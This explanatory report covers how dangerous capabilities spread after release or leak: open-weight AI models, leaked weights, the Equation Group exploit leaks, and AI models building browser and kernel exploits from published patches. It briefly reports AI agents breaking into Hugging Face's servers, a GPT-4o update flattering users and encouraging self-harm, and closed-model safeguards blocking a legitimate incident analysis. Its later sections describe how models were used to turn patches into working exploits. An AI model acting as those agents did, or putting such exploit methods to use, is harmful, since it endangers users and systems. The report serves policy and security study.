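# How dangerous capabilities spread by separate routes after release or leak

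## What is passed on when a capability spreads

A capability is what an actor can do with the tools, knowledge, skill and equipment it has. Dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into other people's computers or producing a lethal virus, usually appear first in one place. For example, a company trains an AI model that finds flaws in software, a government team writes an attack program, or a laboratory engineers a pathogen. Others later gain the same capability by copying what the first group made, rebuilding it from what that group revealed, or developing it independently. Historians and arms-control specialists call this process proliferation and have long studied it in nuclear weapons. It now concerns AI developers too, especially since AI that writes working software attacks became available to the public in 2026.

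An artefact is the thing that someone can copy or steal, such as the file that holds an AI model, the code of an attack program, or a vial of virus. Suppose every copy of a dangerous artefact vanished overnight. Its makers could probably regain the capability after some work, if they had kept their notes and equipment. A rival with the notes but no laboratory would take longer. Someone who had only ever used a copy might have no way to regain it.

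A global campaign had eradicated rinderpest, a cattle plague, by 2011, but more than 40 laboratories in 36 countries still held samples. Scientists in Britain recorded the full genetic sequences of the viruses in the largest archive, then destroyed the last of it on 14 June 2019, according to the Pirbright Institute's *Pirbright destroys final rinderpest virus samples* (2019). King, Rajko-Nenow and colleagues (2020) explain in *Full genome sequencing of archived wild type and vaccine rinderpest virus isolates* that the institute wanted to destroy its stocks but keep the ability to recover the viruses if needed. The project did spare a few reference samples, and the Pirbright Institute's *Rinderpest destruction what happens next* lists five other facilities, in Asia, Africa, Europe and the United States, that belong to the network for holding stocks. Destroying the vials removed the danger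 that the virus would escape from a freezer, but a well-equipped laboratory could still use the sequences to make it again.

Synthetic biology has complicated a much older argument about whether to destroy the last stocks of smallpox virus. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided in the 1990s to destroy them, then repeatedly postponed the date. According to a 2019 WHO document, by 2016 they also had to consider that synthetic biology had made it possible to re-create the virus from public information. WHO reported that an independent advisory group had concluded in 2015 that the risk of smallpox re-emerging had increased. Destroying the stocks would therefore achieve less today than it would have in 1996. How much less depends on how many people have the skill and the laboratory to use the virus's genetic sequence.

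### The four parts of a capability

"Having" a weapon or a model covers four things that can spread separately. The first is the artefact itself. The second is explicit knowledge, meaning anything that people can write down and send to a stranger, such as methods, designs, genetic sequences or computer code. The third is skill, which people learn by practice or from someone who already has it. The fourth is complements, meaning whatever else the work needs, such as computing power, a laboratory, raw materials or money.

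Skill is the easiest of these to overlook because it leaves no file or sample behind. Sociologists of science call it tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that nobody has put into words and that perhaps nobody can. Carrigan (2007) quotes this definition from MacKenzie and Spinardi in *Learning to build the bomb*. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from it that if weapons design stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense be uninvented. Even though the textbooks would survive, anyone who wanted a bomb would have to go through something like the original invention.

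Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* draws evidence from countries that tried to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it. Soviet designers set out to reproduce it with Stalin's full backing, and needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Part of the delay came from producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so missing skill was not the only cause. Britain started with more knowledge because several of its scientists had worked on the bomb, but its copy still took longer than the original project and ended up with a significantly different design.

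Missing skill does not always delay a programme by years. Carrigan describes Iranian engineers whose centrifuges kept destroying themselves, although the engineers had the materials and plenty of written information. By trial and error, they traced the problem to a small habit of the technicians who assembled the machines, losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks. Carrigan also found that states with successful programmes almost never hired foreign weapons scientists. They sent their own people abroad to train and then brought them home, as one would expect if skill resides in people. The delay also depends on how good the copy has to be. Mackenzie and Spinardi themselves accepted that a group willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

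The complements a capability depends on are more visible. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives an admittedly incomplete list of what a nuclear programme needs besides the will, including fissile material, processing plants, computing power, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A state that surrendered its warheads but kept everything on that list would still be close to having a bomb. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) argues that disarmament therefore becomes hard to reverse only when a state dismantles the whole complex, including its materials, competencies and institutions, and lets the tacit knowledge erode.

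### AI models and software flaws

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and code that specifies how a computer should combine them, called the architecture. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the model a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Post-training then steers the model towards answers that people rate highly. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains that post-training makes a model more likely to be helpful and less likely to be offensive. It is also one of the stages at which developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests.

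Running a finished model is far cheaper than training one, so whoever obtains the weights skips the most expensive step. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in 2025, fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller needs 16 gigabytes, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of when to release AI models. The saving shrinks over time because better chips and more efficient algorithms make training cheaper. Seger and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million for training GPT-3, the most powerful model available in June 2020, and of $450,000 for training an equally powerful model by September 2022.

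Developers give people access to models in two main ways. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's own computers and never receive the weights, so the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Many developers call such models "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact because the developers often keep the training data or training code to themselves. Seger and colleagues stress that publication cannot be undone, because the developer cannot call back copies or make anyone install a corrected version.

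A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use. An exploit is a program or an input that uses the mistake to gain control over a system. A patch is the vendor's corrected code. It protects only machines whose owners install it, so an exploit can keep working long after the vendor has fixed the flaw. Researchers who discover a vulnerability often tell the vendor first and the public later, to leave time for a patch. Commey examines the same arrangement for AI models, a "defender-first window" in which selected defenders get a model before everyone else.

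| Part of the capability | AI model | Exploit | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact | The weights | The working attack code | A live sample |
| Explicit knowledge | Architecture, training code, published research | A description of the flaw, the text of the patch | Genetic sequence, scientific papers |
| Skill | Managing large training runs; getting good work out of the model | Judging which flaws matter and adapting code to a real system | Hands-on laboratory practice |
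| Complements | Chips, electricity, data | Computers, and targets that still have the flaw | A suitable laboratory, equipment and materials |

Leaked or released material varies in how much of its makers' skill it passes on. Klaus Fuchs's description of the atomic bomb did not give its recipients the skill of the people who built it. Model weights contain the result of the developer's skill in a form that works without the developer, so a person who could never have trained the model can run it. That person still needs the hardware and enough competence to put the output to use.

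### Release, leaks and routes

A release happens when the holder of an artefact decides to let others have it. A leak happens when the artefact gets out without that decision, through a thief, an insider or a mistake. A route is the way somebody else comes to hold the capability after a release or leak, and there are three.

Copying means obtaining the artefact itself, as when someone downloads published weights or steals unpublished ones. Reverse engineering means rebuilding the capability from what the source reveals, for instance by taking apart a captured program or studying a patch to find the flaw it repairs. It includes distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one without seeing the older model's weights. Independent development means reaching the capability without using anything from the source.

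Commey's list is longer and includes theft, leakage, distillation, independent development, releases by foreign or competing developers, and access bought through intermediaries. Most of these fit under the three headings. A competitor's release can fall under more than one, because the competitor may have developed its model independently while everyone else copies it. Bought access fits poorly because the customer can use the capability only while the account lasts, and keeps nothing afterwards unless they have distilled the model in that time.

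A capability can spread by any of these routes without an identical copy being made. An actor needs only an adequate substitute, meaning something other than the original that lets them do the same specified task. Seger and colleagues point out that outsiders who train a model from its published code may well end up with different weights that perform just as well, or better. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task. Commey notes that one model might replace another for discovering vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided. A claim that a capability "is already out there" is therefore too vague to be very informative unless it names the task.

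An actor does not have the capability as soon as it gets the artefact. For releases such as Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, Commey counts time only from when an actor has both the weights and the complements. An actor needs only one route to succeed, so the fastest of several routes determines how long it waits. Because it needs every part of that route, it is not ready until the last part is in place. A group that can download weights today, get chips in three months and train its staff in six will be ready in six months if it does these things at the same time, and in nine if the staff cannot start training until the chips arrive.

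### Two senses of "independent"

In debates about whether secrecy works, people often say that a rival could get the same capability "independently". The word has two meanings, which support different conclusions.

A capability is causally independent of a source if its developers used nothing that came from the source. Distillation does not produce an independent capability, because it relies on the original model's answers. It is still a separate route from theft, since a customer who collects enough answers may reproduce the capability even if the company secures its weights perfectly. The Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory tested whether a small nation could design a nuclear bomb, came closer to independence. According to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, the laboratory gave the job to three young physicists who knew nothing of weapons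 design and could consult only unclassified material. But even they knew a bomb was possible because one had already been built, so full causal independence may be rare once the first success is public.

Two routes are statistically independent if the chance that one succeeds is the same whether the other opens or closes. Routes can be causally independent without being statistically independent. For example, two AI laboratories that never communicate or see each other's models are causally independent, but both read the same published research and buy the same chips. A new training method or generation of hardware may therefore lead both to succeed within the same few months, and a chip shortage may hold both back.

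Suppose two laboratories each have an even chance of succeeding within a year. The probability that at least one succeeds is 75% (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) if their outcomes are independent, but only 50% if they always succeed or fail together.

Commey's model assumes that the routes are statistically independent. Each route has an acquisition rate, λ, the chance per unit of time that an actor obtains an adequate substitute by that route. The rates add up, and the average wait for the first success by any route is one divided by their total. A single route with a rate of 0.5 a year has an average wait of two years. Adding a second route with a rate of 0.2 raises the total to 0.7 and cuts the wait to about 1.4 years. Commey states that the independence assumption rules out common shocks, which are events that speed up or slow down several routes at once. If routes tend to open together, adding their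 rates underestimates the wait for the first success.

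## Open release and leaks

Copying is the most direct of the three routes, and for AI models also the most complete, because a copy of a model's weights is identical to the original and performs equally well. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

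### What the holder of a copy gets

Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own or rented computers for as long as they have the hardware, without an account or permission. Some customers want this, and the French company Mistral markets Le Chonk, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, to businesses and public bodies for cyber defence. It stresses that nobody can cut off access centrally, according to the-geek.ru's *Mistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами*.

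A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

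Websites that host models can delete them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, considers this a significant barrier to casual misusers. Motivated people can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. Licences are a weaker barrier. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people in China allegedly used its models for military purposes anyway.

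Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer can no longer see how people use the model. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could discover this and ban the accounts partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would probably never have known.

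### Abilities that appear after release

Irreversible release worries people more because developers can't find out beforehand everything a model will ever be able to do. They can test only for abilities that people know how to draw out at the time. A model may also have latent capabilities, which its weights already support but nobody has yet found a way to draw out.

The clearest example comes from mathematics. In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, but did not disclose how it was trained. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get similar results. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open-weight model already released by the Chinese company Alibaba. From a pool of 59,029 questions, they selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Google's Gemini model had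 written out its reasoning and answer to each, and the researchers trained Qwen to imitate these. The training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors, or about seven processor-hours.

They then had a program add the word "Wait" whenever the running model tried to finish its reasoning early. This kept the model reasoning and often led it to check its work and correct a mistake. They tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and doctoral-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

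| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as released | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After training on 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| After training, and made to reason for longer | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

After training on 1,000 worked examples, the model went from solving 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 to solving 17. So few examples could hardly have taught it that much mathematics, and only 53.6% of the worked answers were correct. Training on all 59,000 questions brought no substantial further gain. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the weights and that the examples mainly brought it out.

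The result depended heavily on how the researchers chose the 1,000 examples. Models trained on examples chosen in simpler ways scored about 30% worse on AIME on average. The researchers also needed a stronger model to write the examples, and the retrained model stayed well behind o1-preview on the science questions, perhaps because longer reasoning cannot replace facts that a model never learned. But the researchers published their data and code, so other people could try the same method on other models, including ones released before anyone was training models to reason this way.

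Further training on new data can also give a model abilities that its developer left out. *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report on open-weight models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), quotes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on Evo, an AI model of DNA. Less than a month after Evo's release, somebody had trained it further on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The Center inferred that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous capability is "far from final" once the weights are public.

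Developers can allow for some of this by trying to make their own models dangerous before release. OpenAI trained versions of its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes before releasing them, and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That is better evidence than a test of the unmodified model, but it covers only the training methods that OpenAI knew and tried in 2025. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend testing again whenever training methods or tools change materially. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Tse and colleagues accept that if a released model proves too dangerous, the developer cannot withdraw it and others will have to deal with the consequences.

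A more lasting precaution is to filter hazardous material out of the training data, since nobody can extract knowledge that a model never acquired. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering resisted later harmful training ten times more effectively than defences that developers added afterwards. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has greatly reduced what some models know about dangerous biology, but that one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Users can also supply the missing information when they run the model.

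### Leaks to a few holders

A public release gives the weights to thousands of people whom the developer cannot identify. A leak may begin with one thief or a handful of people, and the authorities might be able to find them and recover the file. Barnett accepts that they might stop the weights spreading beyond a limited group, but thinks it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

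A file can be copied without changing the original or leaving a trace on it, so a suspect who hands over a disk cannot prove that no other copy exists. Even a cooperative developer would struggle to prove that it had deleted a model. Barnett explains that normal training already spreads many copies of the weights across different chips and saves further versions along the way. A developer that wanted to keep a secret copy could extract one more easily than an outsider could. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

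Leaked weights are also more likely to spread further when more people or groups hold them. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance per year of passing the weights on or publishing them, independently of the others. With two holders, the chance that at least one does is about 10% in the first year and 40% over five years. With ten holders, it is about 40% in the first year and 92% over five. The 5% is invented, but the example shows why a leak that shows no sign of spreading for a few months may still spread later.

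The chance that a leaked model spreads further depends on who holds it. An intelligence service that steals a model to gain an advantage has good reason not to share it. A leak to such a service might stay small for years even if nobody contains it, although the service would be among the actors most able to use the model. Someone who wants to embarrass the developer has a strong reason to publish it. Material stolen in secret can also become public later, as happened when outsiders published attack tools belonging to the US National Security Agency.

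The best-known leak of AI weights began with a controlled release. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed to use them only for non-commercial work. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan to a torrent, a file-sharing method in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. Meta sent takedown requests, but the weights stayed public because there was no central copy to remove.

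Others quickly built on the leaked weights of Meta's LLaMA model. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smaller versions on a laptop. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before releasing the model. Even after the leak, Meta released the successor, Llama 2, in July for anyone to download and for most companies to use commercially.

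The LLaMA leak shows that requiring people to apply for access does little to protect a model's weights once many people have them. It is weaker evidence about whether a government could contain a leak, because Meta had given the weights to many people and nobody seriously tried to track down every copy. The model was also not dangerous enough to justify such an effort.

In a similar but smaller leak in January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, confirmed that Miqu was an older Mistral model that an early customer's employee had leaked.

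### Theft of frontier weights

Neither LLaMA nor Miqu was the most capable model of its day, and neither leak required breaking into the developer's systems. No theft or leak of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed as of December 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. For 2026, the only evidence is the lack of public reports, which is weaker. A thief who wanted to keep an advantage would stay silent, and a developer might not notice the loss or might not announce it.

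There are reasons to expect attempts to steal closed models. They cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are on average more capable than open-weight models, so a stolen copy would be very valuable. It could also be more dangerous than a model prepared for open release, because its developer would not have filtered its training data or tested it with open release in mind.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their model weights against criminal groups and insiders, others have made no public commitment, and AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Some improvements could come fairly quickly, but securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

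Intruders have reached other parts of these companies. The same report mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. In October 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #192* that red teamers, who attack systems to test them, had got into Anthropic's internal messaging through flaws in other companies' software. Reading a company's messages is far less serious than copying its weights, but this shows that a developer's security depends partly on its suppliers.

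### What a copy leaves out

A person with a terabyte of weights still needs a machine that can run them. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors to train but only a few to run. Thirteen processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold a terabyte, and fewer would be needed with newer processors that have more memory. Most households could not afford this hardware, but a company could, and anyone who can rent cloud computers does not need to own it.

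Computing power limits how much someone with a copy of the model can do with it more than whether they can use it at all. Running thousands of copies at once to attack many targets takes far more computing power than answering a few questions about a laboratory problem, which takes very little. Wealthy groups and states therefore gain the most from a leak of a very large model.

Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into four groups. Ordinary users run a model unmodified, with tools made by others. Skilled developers can modify a model on a single machine. Professional teams can fully retrain a model and build larger systems around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the developer's own. Because the largest models need so much hardware and skill, they expect the added risk from these models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

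A shortage of expertise protects the public less once a capable group removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, because ordinary users can then download the modified model without needing that group's skill. They may still lack the hardware to run the largest models, but they can run smaller ones such as gpt-oss.

Other kinds of expertise are harder to get from a downloaded model. NTIA pointed out that information may not be the main obstacle to making a biological or chemical weapon, because someone still needs laboratory equipment and the skill to produce the agent. In 2024 it also judged that no existing model helped with such weapons more than the internet already did. Those models were much weaker than the models of 2026, so that judgement should not count as evidence about current ones. Producing an agent still requires a laboratory, but a model that can help correct laboratory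 mistakes may make up for some missing skill.

Hacking has no comparable physical step, so an attacker with a copy of the weights is closer to a finished capability. But NTIA expected some hackers not to use models, because learning to use one takes time and money and their existing tools already work. These reasons seem most likely to deter criminals who are doing well without AI, and would matter less to people who could not have carried out an attack before.

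### The benefits, and the difficulty of waiting

NTIA named stronger cyber defence, more safety research and outside audits as public safety benefits of open weights. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers instead of sending sensitive data to another company. Universities can study how a model works internally, which closed services rarely allow. Outsiders can check a developer's safety claims, although NTIA noted that a thorough audit needs more than the weights.

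Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, co-wrote a paper that makes a similar case. In it, Casper and colleagues credit open weights with enabling wider research and spreading power among more people. They cite the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people in poorer regions can adapt open models to languages and tasks that large companies neglect.

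A 2026 incident showed how open weights can help defenders. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models. Their safeguards misclassified its analysis of the attack as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models, CBS News reported. In a letter that July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to attackers'. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign.

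These benefits and the risks both come from the freedom to use a model without the developer's involvement, so a rule that removes one will usually reduce the other. A company that holds back a harmless model can publish it a year later, losing a year of research and use, but it cannot undo the release of a dangerous one. This favours waiting when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, though waiting does more harm if attackers already have something as good and defenders do not.

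According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act as capabilities grew. That was sensible for the models of the time, but a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will usually get it from models that are already public, and it can then restrict only later ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that each release may add an acceptable amount of risk compared with what already exists, while the total risk becomes substantial.

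*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) regards the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable and calls for society to build resilience to them. For individual releases, Tse and colleagues suggest giving trusted testers access before the public, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. This gives defenders a head start and lets the developer look for serious problems while it can still withhold the weights.

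## Rebuilding attack software from captured tools and published fixes

Reverse engineering depends on how much the original reveals when it is used, and attack software reveals a lot. An exploit must reach the target's computer to work, so anyone recording that computer's network traffic may capture it. The vendor's patch can also reveal the flaw, even if nobody has ever attacked it, since some of the flaws vendors fix are found by their own staff.

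### The Equation Group's tools

Equation Group is security researchers' name for a highly skilled hacking team that they widely link to the US National Security Agency. Several other groups got its tools, though not all in the same way.

The best-documented way these tools spread was through a leak. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing samples of what it said were Equation Group tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder. On 14 April 2017, it made a large bundle public, according to a memo from CERT-EU (2019), the computer security team of the European Union's institutions. The bundle included EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows, and DoublePulsar, a backdoor program that gives an intruder continuing access to a computer.

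In May 2017 attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. NotPetya, which followed in June, posed as the same kind of program but destroyed data. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from both attacks in the billions of dollars. Nobody seriously disputes that the leaked tools led to these attacks, because both came within three months of the release and used code from it. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

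Those attackers copied a finished exploit, so they did not need to find the flaw themselves. Microsoft had issued a patch in March 2017, a month before the release and two months before WannaCry. WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had not installed the patch. NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords, so once inside an organisation it reached patched machines too.

In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that another group, Buckeye (also called APT3), had been using some of the same tools long before the leak. CERT-EU describes the group as Chinese. Symantec's report *Buckeye* dates the earliest known use to 31 March 2016, against a target in Hong Kong, with an attack on an educational institution in Belgium an hour later. The Shadow Brokers did not publish anything until more than four months later.

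Buckeye's tools also differed from the leaked ones. Its version of DoublePulsar could run on newer editions of Windows and had an extra layer of disguise, which Symantec thought the original authors might have written. Buckeye installed it with an exploit tool called Bemstour, which relied on two flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about. Two of the leaked Equation Group exploits also used one of these flaws. Bemstour and those two exploits each used a different flaw to find out how the target's memory was arranged. The one Bemstour used was not patched until March 2019.

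Buckeye therefore seems to have copied some parts and built others. If the Equation Group's programmers did write the disguise, Buckeye must have had some of their code. Bemstour looks more like Buckeye's own work. Symantec's best-supported explanation was that Buckeye had captured network traffic, perhaps during an Equation Group attack, and built its own version of the tools from it. Symantec considered theft from a poorly secured server, or a leak by an insider, less consistent with the technical evidence. It also noticed that Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the program the Equation Group used to manage its tools. That fits the capture of traffic, since an attacker would have no reason to send such a program to a victim.

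Symantec's technical report nevertheless states that how Buckeye got the tools "remains unknown", and CERT-EU agreed. Symantec's press release, reproduced in Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, presents capture as fact, calling this the first case the company had seen of a group recovering unknown tools used against it and turning them on others. The technical report is the better guide, and it treats capture as only the most likely of three explanations.

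The Buckeye group seemed to stop operating in mid-2017, and that November the United States indicted three alleged members. But attackers kept using Bemstour and the DoublePulsar variant with different malware until at least September 2018. Symantec could not tell whether Buckeye had continued in secret or had passed the tools to somebody else. Symantec's most recent sample of Bemstour dated from 23 March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft patched the second flaw, so somebody was still developing Bemstour at that point.

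Check Point, an Israeli security company, described a similar case in February 2021. In March 2017 Microsoft had patched a Windows flaw after the defence company Lockheed Martin reported an exploit for it. Microsoft attributed the exploit to APT31, another group that researchers link to China. Check Point compared that exploit with the files from the Shadow Brokers leak and concluded that APT31 had cloned EpMe, an Equation Group exploit from 2013. It estimated that APT31 made the clone, which Check Point named Jian, in 2014 and was using it by 2015, about two years before the leak.

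Check Point was confident that APT31's Jian was a clone of an Equation Group program, because the code of the two matched too closely for coincidence. It was much less sure how APT31 got the original. APT31 might have captured it during an Equation Group attack on a Chinese target or while both groups were inside the same third party's network, or it might have broken into the Equation Group's infrastructure.

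The dates in the Buckeye and Jian cases rule out the Shadow Brokers' public releases as the source. The tools could still have been stolen, because the Shadow Brokers must have obtained them some time before publishing them, and others could have done the same. But both cases make it plausible that a competent rival could obtain a secret exploit when an agency uses it against them.

### How a patch reveals a flaw

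Capturing an exploit takes luck or good surveillance, but anyone can get a patch. Suppose a program copies text from a web page into a fixed amount of memory without checking that the text fits, and the new version adds a check. A skilled reader who compares the two versions can infer that the old one mishandles text that is too long. The reader still has to find a way to reach the faulty code from outside, and then turn what may be only a crash into control of the program. These steps usually take much longer than spotting the change.

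Comparing versions is easiest when the source code is public, as it is for the web browser Firefox. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Firefox's developer, Mozilla, publishes security fixes in the code before it ships the version that contains them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. Mozilla also keeps security bug reports private until most users have updated, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. It holds back some of the tests that check whether a flaw has returned, because such a test can show exactly what triggers the flaw.

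The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines. For Firefox, it includes the wait for the next release and then the time each user takes to install it. Until the release comes out, users cannot protect themselves by updating. Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows, so an attacker normally has to wait for the patch and compare the compiled programs. By then users can install the patch too, though many will not do so for days or weeks.

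Studying a published fix helps an attacker only if the exploit is ready before users install the update. If the fix is public for 18 days before the update is released, an expert who needs three weeks to build an exploit will be too late to attack anyone who updates promptly. An expert who needs two days can attack any user for the remaining 16 days.

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a study of how fast its models could build exploits from published fixes. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested the models on Firefox and Windows flaws disclosed in January and February, too late to be in the models' training data. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time and not available to the general public, worked without human help from 18 Firefox patches and built eight exploits that could run an attacker's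 code. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* puts the time for all eight at about twelve hours. The first was ready within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before Mozilla shipped the corrected browser.

Mythos Preview also worked from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without the source code. It produced eight complete exploits that gave a user with few privileges full control of the machine. Keeping source code secret therefore did not stop the model, although decompiling a program (turning the compiled version back into readable code) adds work. Anthropic's publicly available models did much worse on Firefox, even with their safeguards switched off. Opus 4.8 built two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each.

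Anthropic argues that a shortage of reverse engineers used to hold attackers back most at this step, and that frontier models have largely removed this limit. Its study tested its own models, and most of them failed on most of the patches. Anthropic also still controlled access to the best ones.

### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

In autumn 2026 researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried the same kind of attack with GLM-5.3, a model that Z.AI had released in August and that anyone can download. The goal was a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The visitor would only have to load the page. A real attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the small files that keep people logged in to websites.

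The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a copy of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version came out. They told the model to look for fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It then worked alone for up to 48 hours. GLM-5.3 had to recognise which changes concerned security, choose which flaws to use, and combine them into an attack.

It succeeded against all six Firefox versions that they tested, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. These versions were current from 17 September to 26 October, so Mozilla replaced each one after about a week on average. The fastest attempt took about 12 hours.

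In one attempt, GLM-5.3 noticed a forthcoming fix for a memory bug and found a way to read and change memory inside Firefox. The browser's other defences still kept it from reading the file. The model then diagnosed crashes, dropped failed approaches and added more stages until the page worked.

Attacks on the most recent versions required not only the published fixes but also a flaw that nobody had made public. KIberblick reports that GLM-5.3 rediscovered this flaw on its own in every attempt, so the experiment tested more than the ability to read patches. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. They did not establish whether similar attacks would work against 159.0, but expected the fix to make them substantially harder.

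Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, excluding preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. They meant to simulate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a hacker would not have had that budget or their experience of getting good work out of models. A real attacker might need less preparation, because some of theirs served to make the test fair. The $1,000 is best read as the cost of another attack for someone who already has a working set-up.

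Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on those too. They warned against concluding that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

No company that ran GLM-5.3 for the researchers, including Z.AI, blocked or refused the work. The researchers had told the model that the work was a security exercise, but otherwise did what a real attacker would do. Better monitoring by those companies might catch some attackers, but not those who run the weights on their own hardware.

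An exploit is also only part of an attack. An attacker still has to set up the malicious website and get people to visit it, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert, who had earlier argued that people were exaggerating the dangers of open models, accepts that this is doable and could have serious consequences. Epoch's experiment stopped at a page that worked in a laboratory, so it gives no estimate of how many people a criminal could have robbed.

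### Shortening the patch gap

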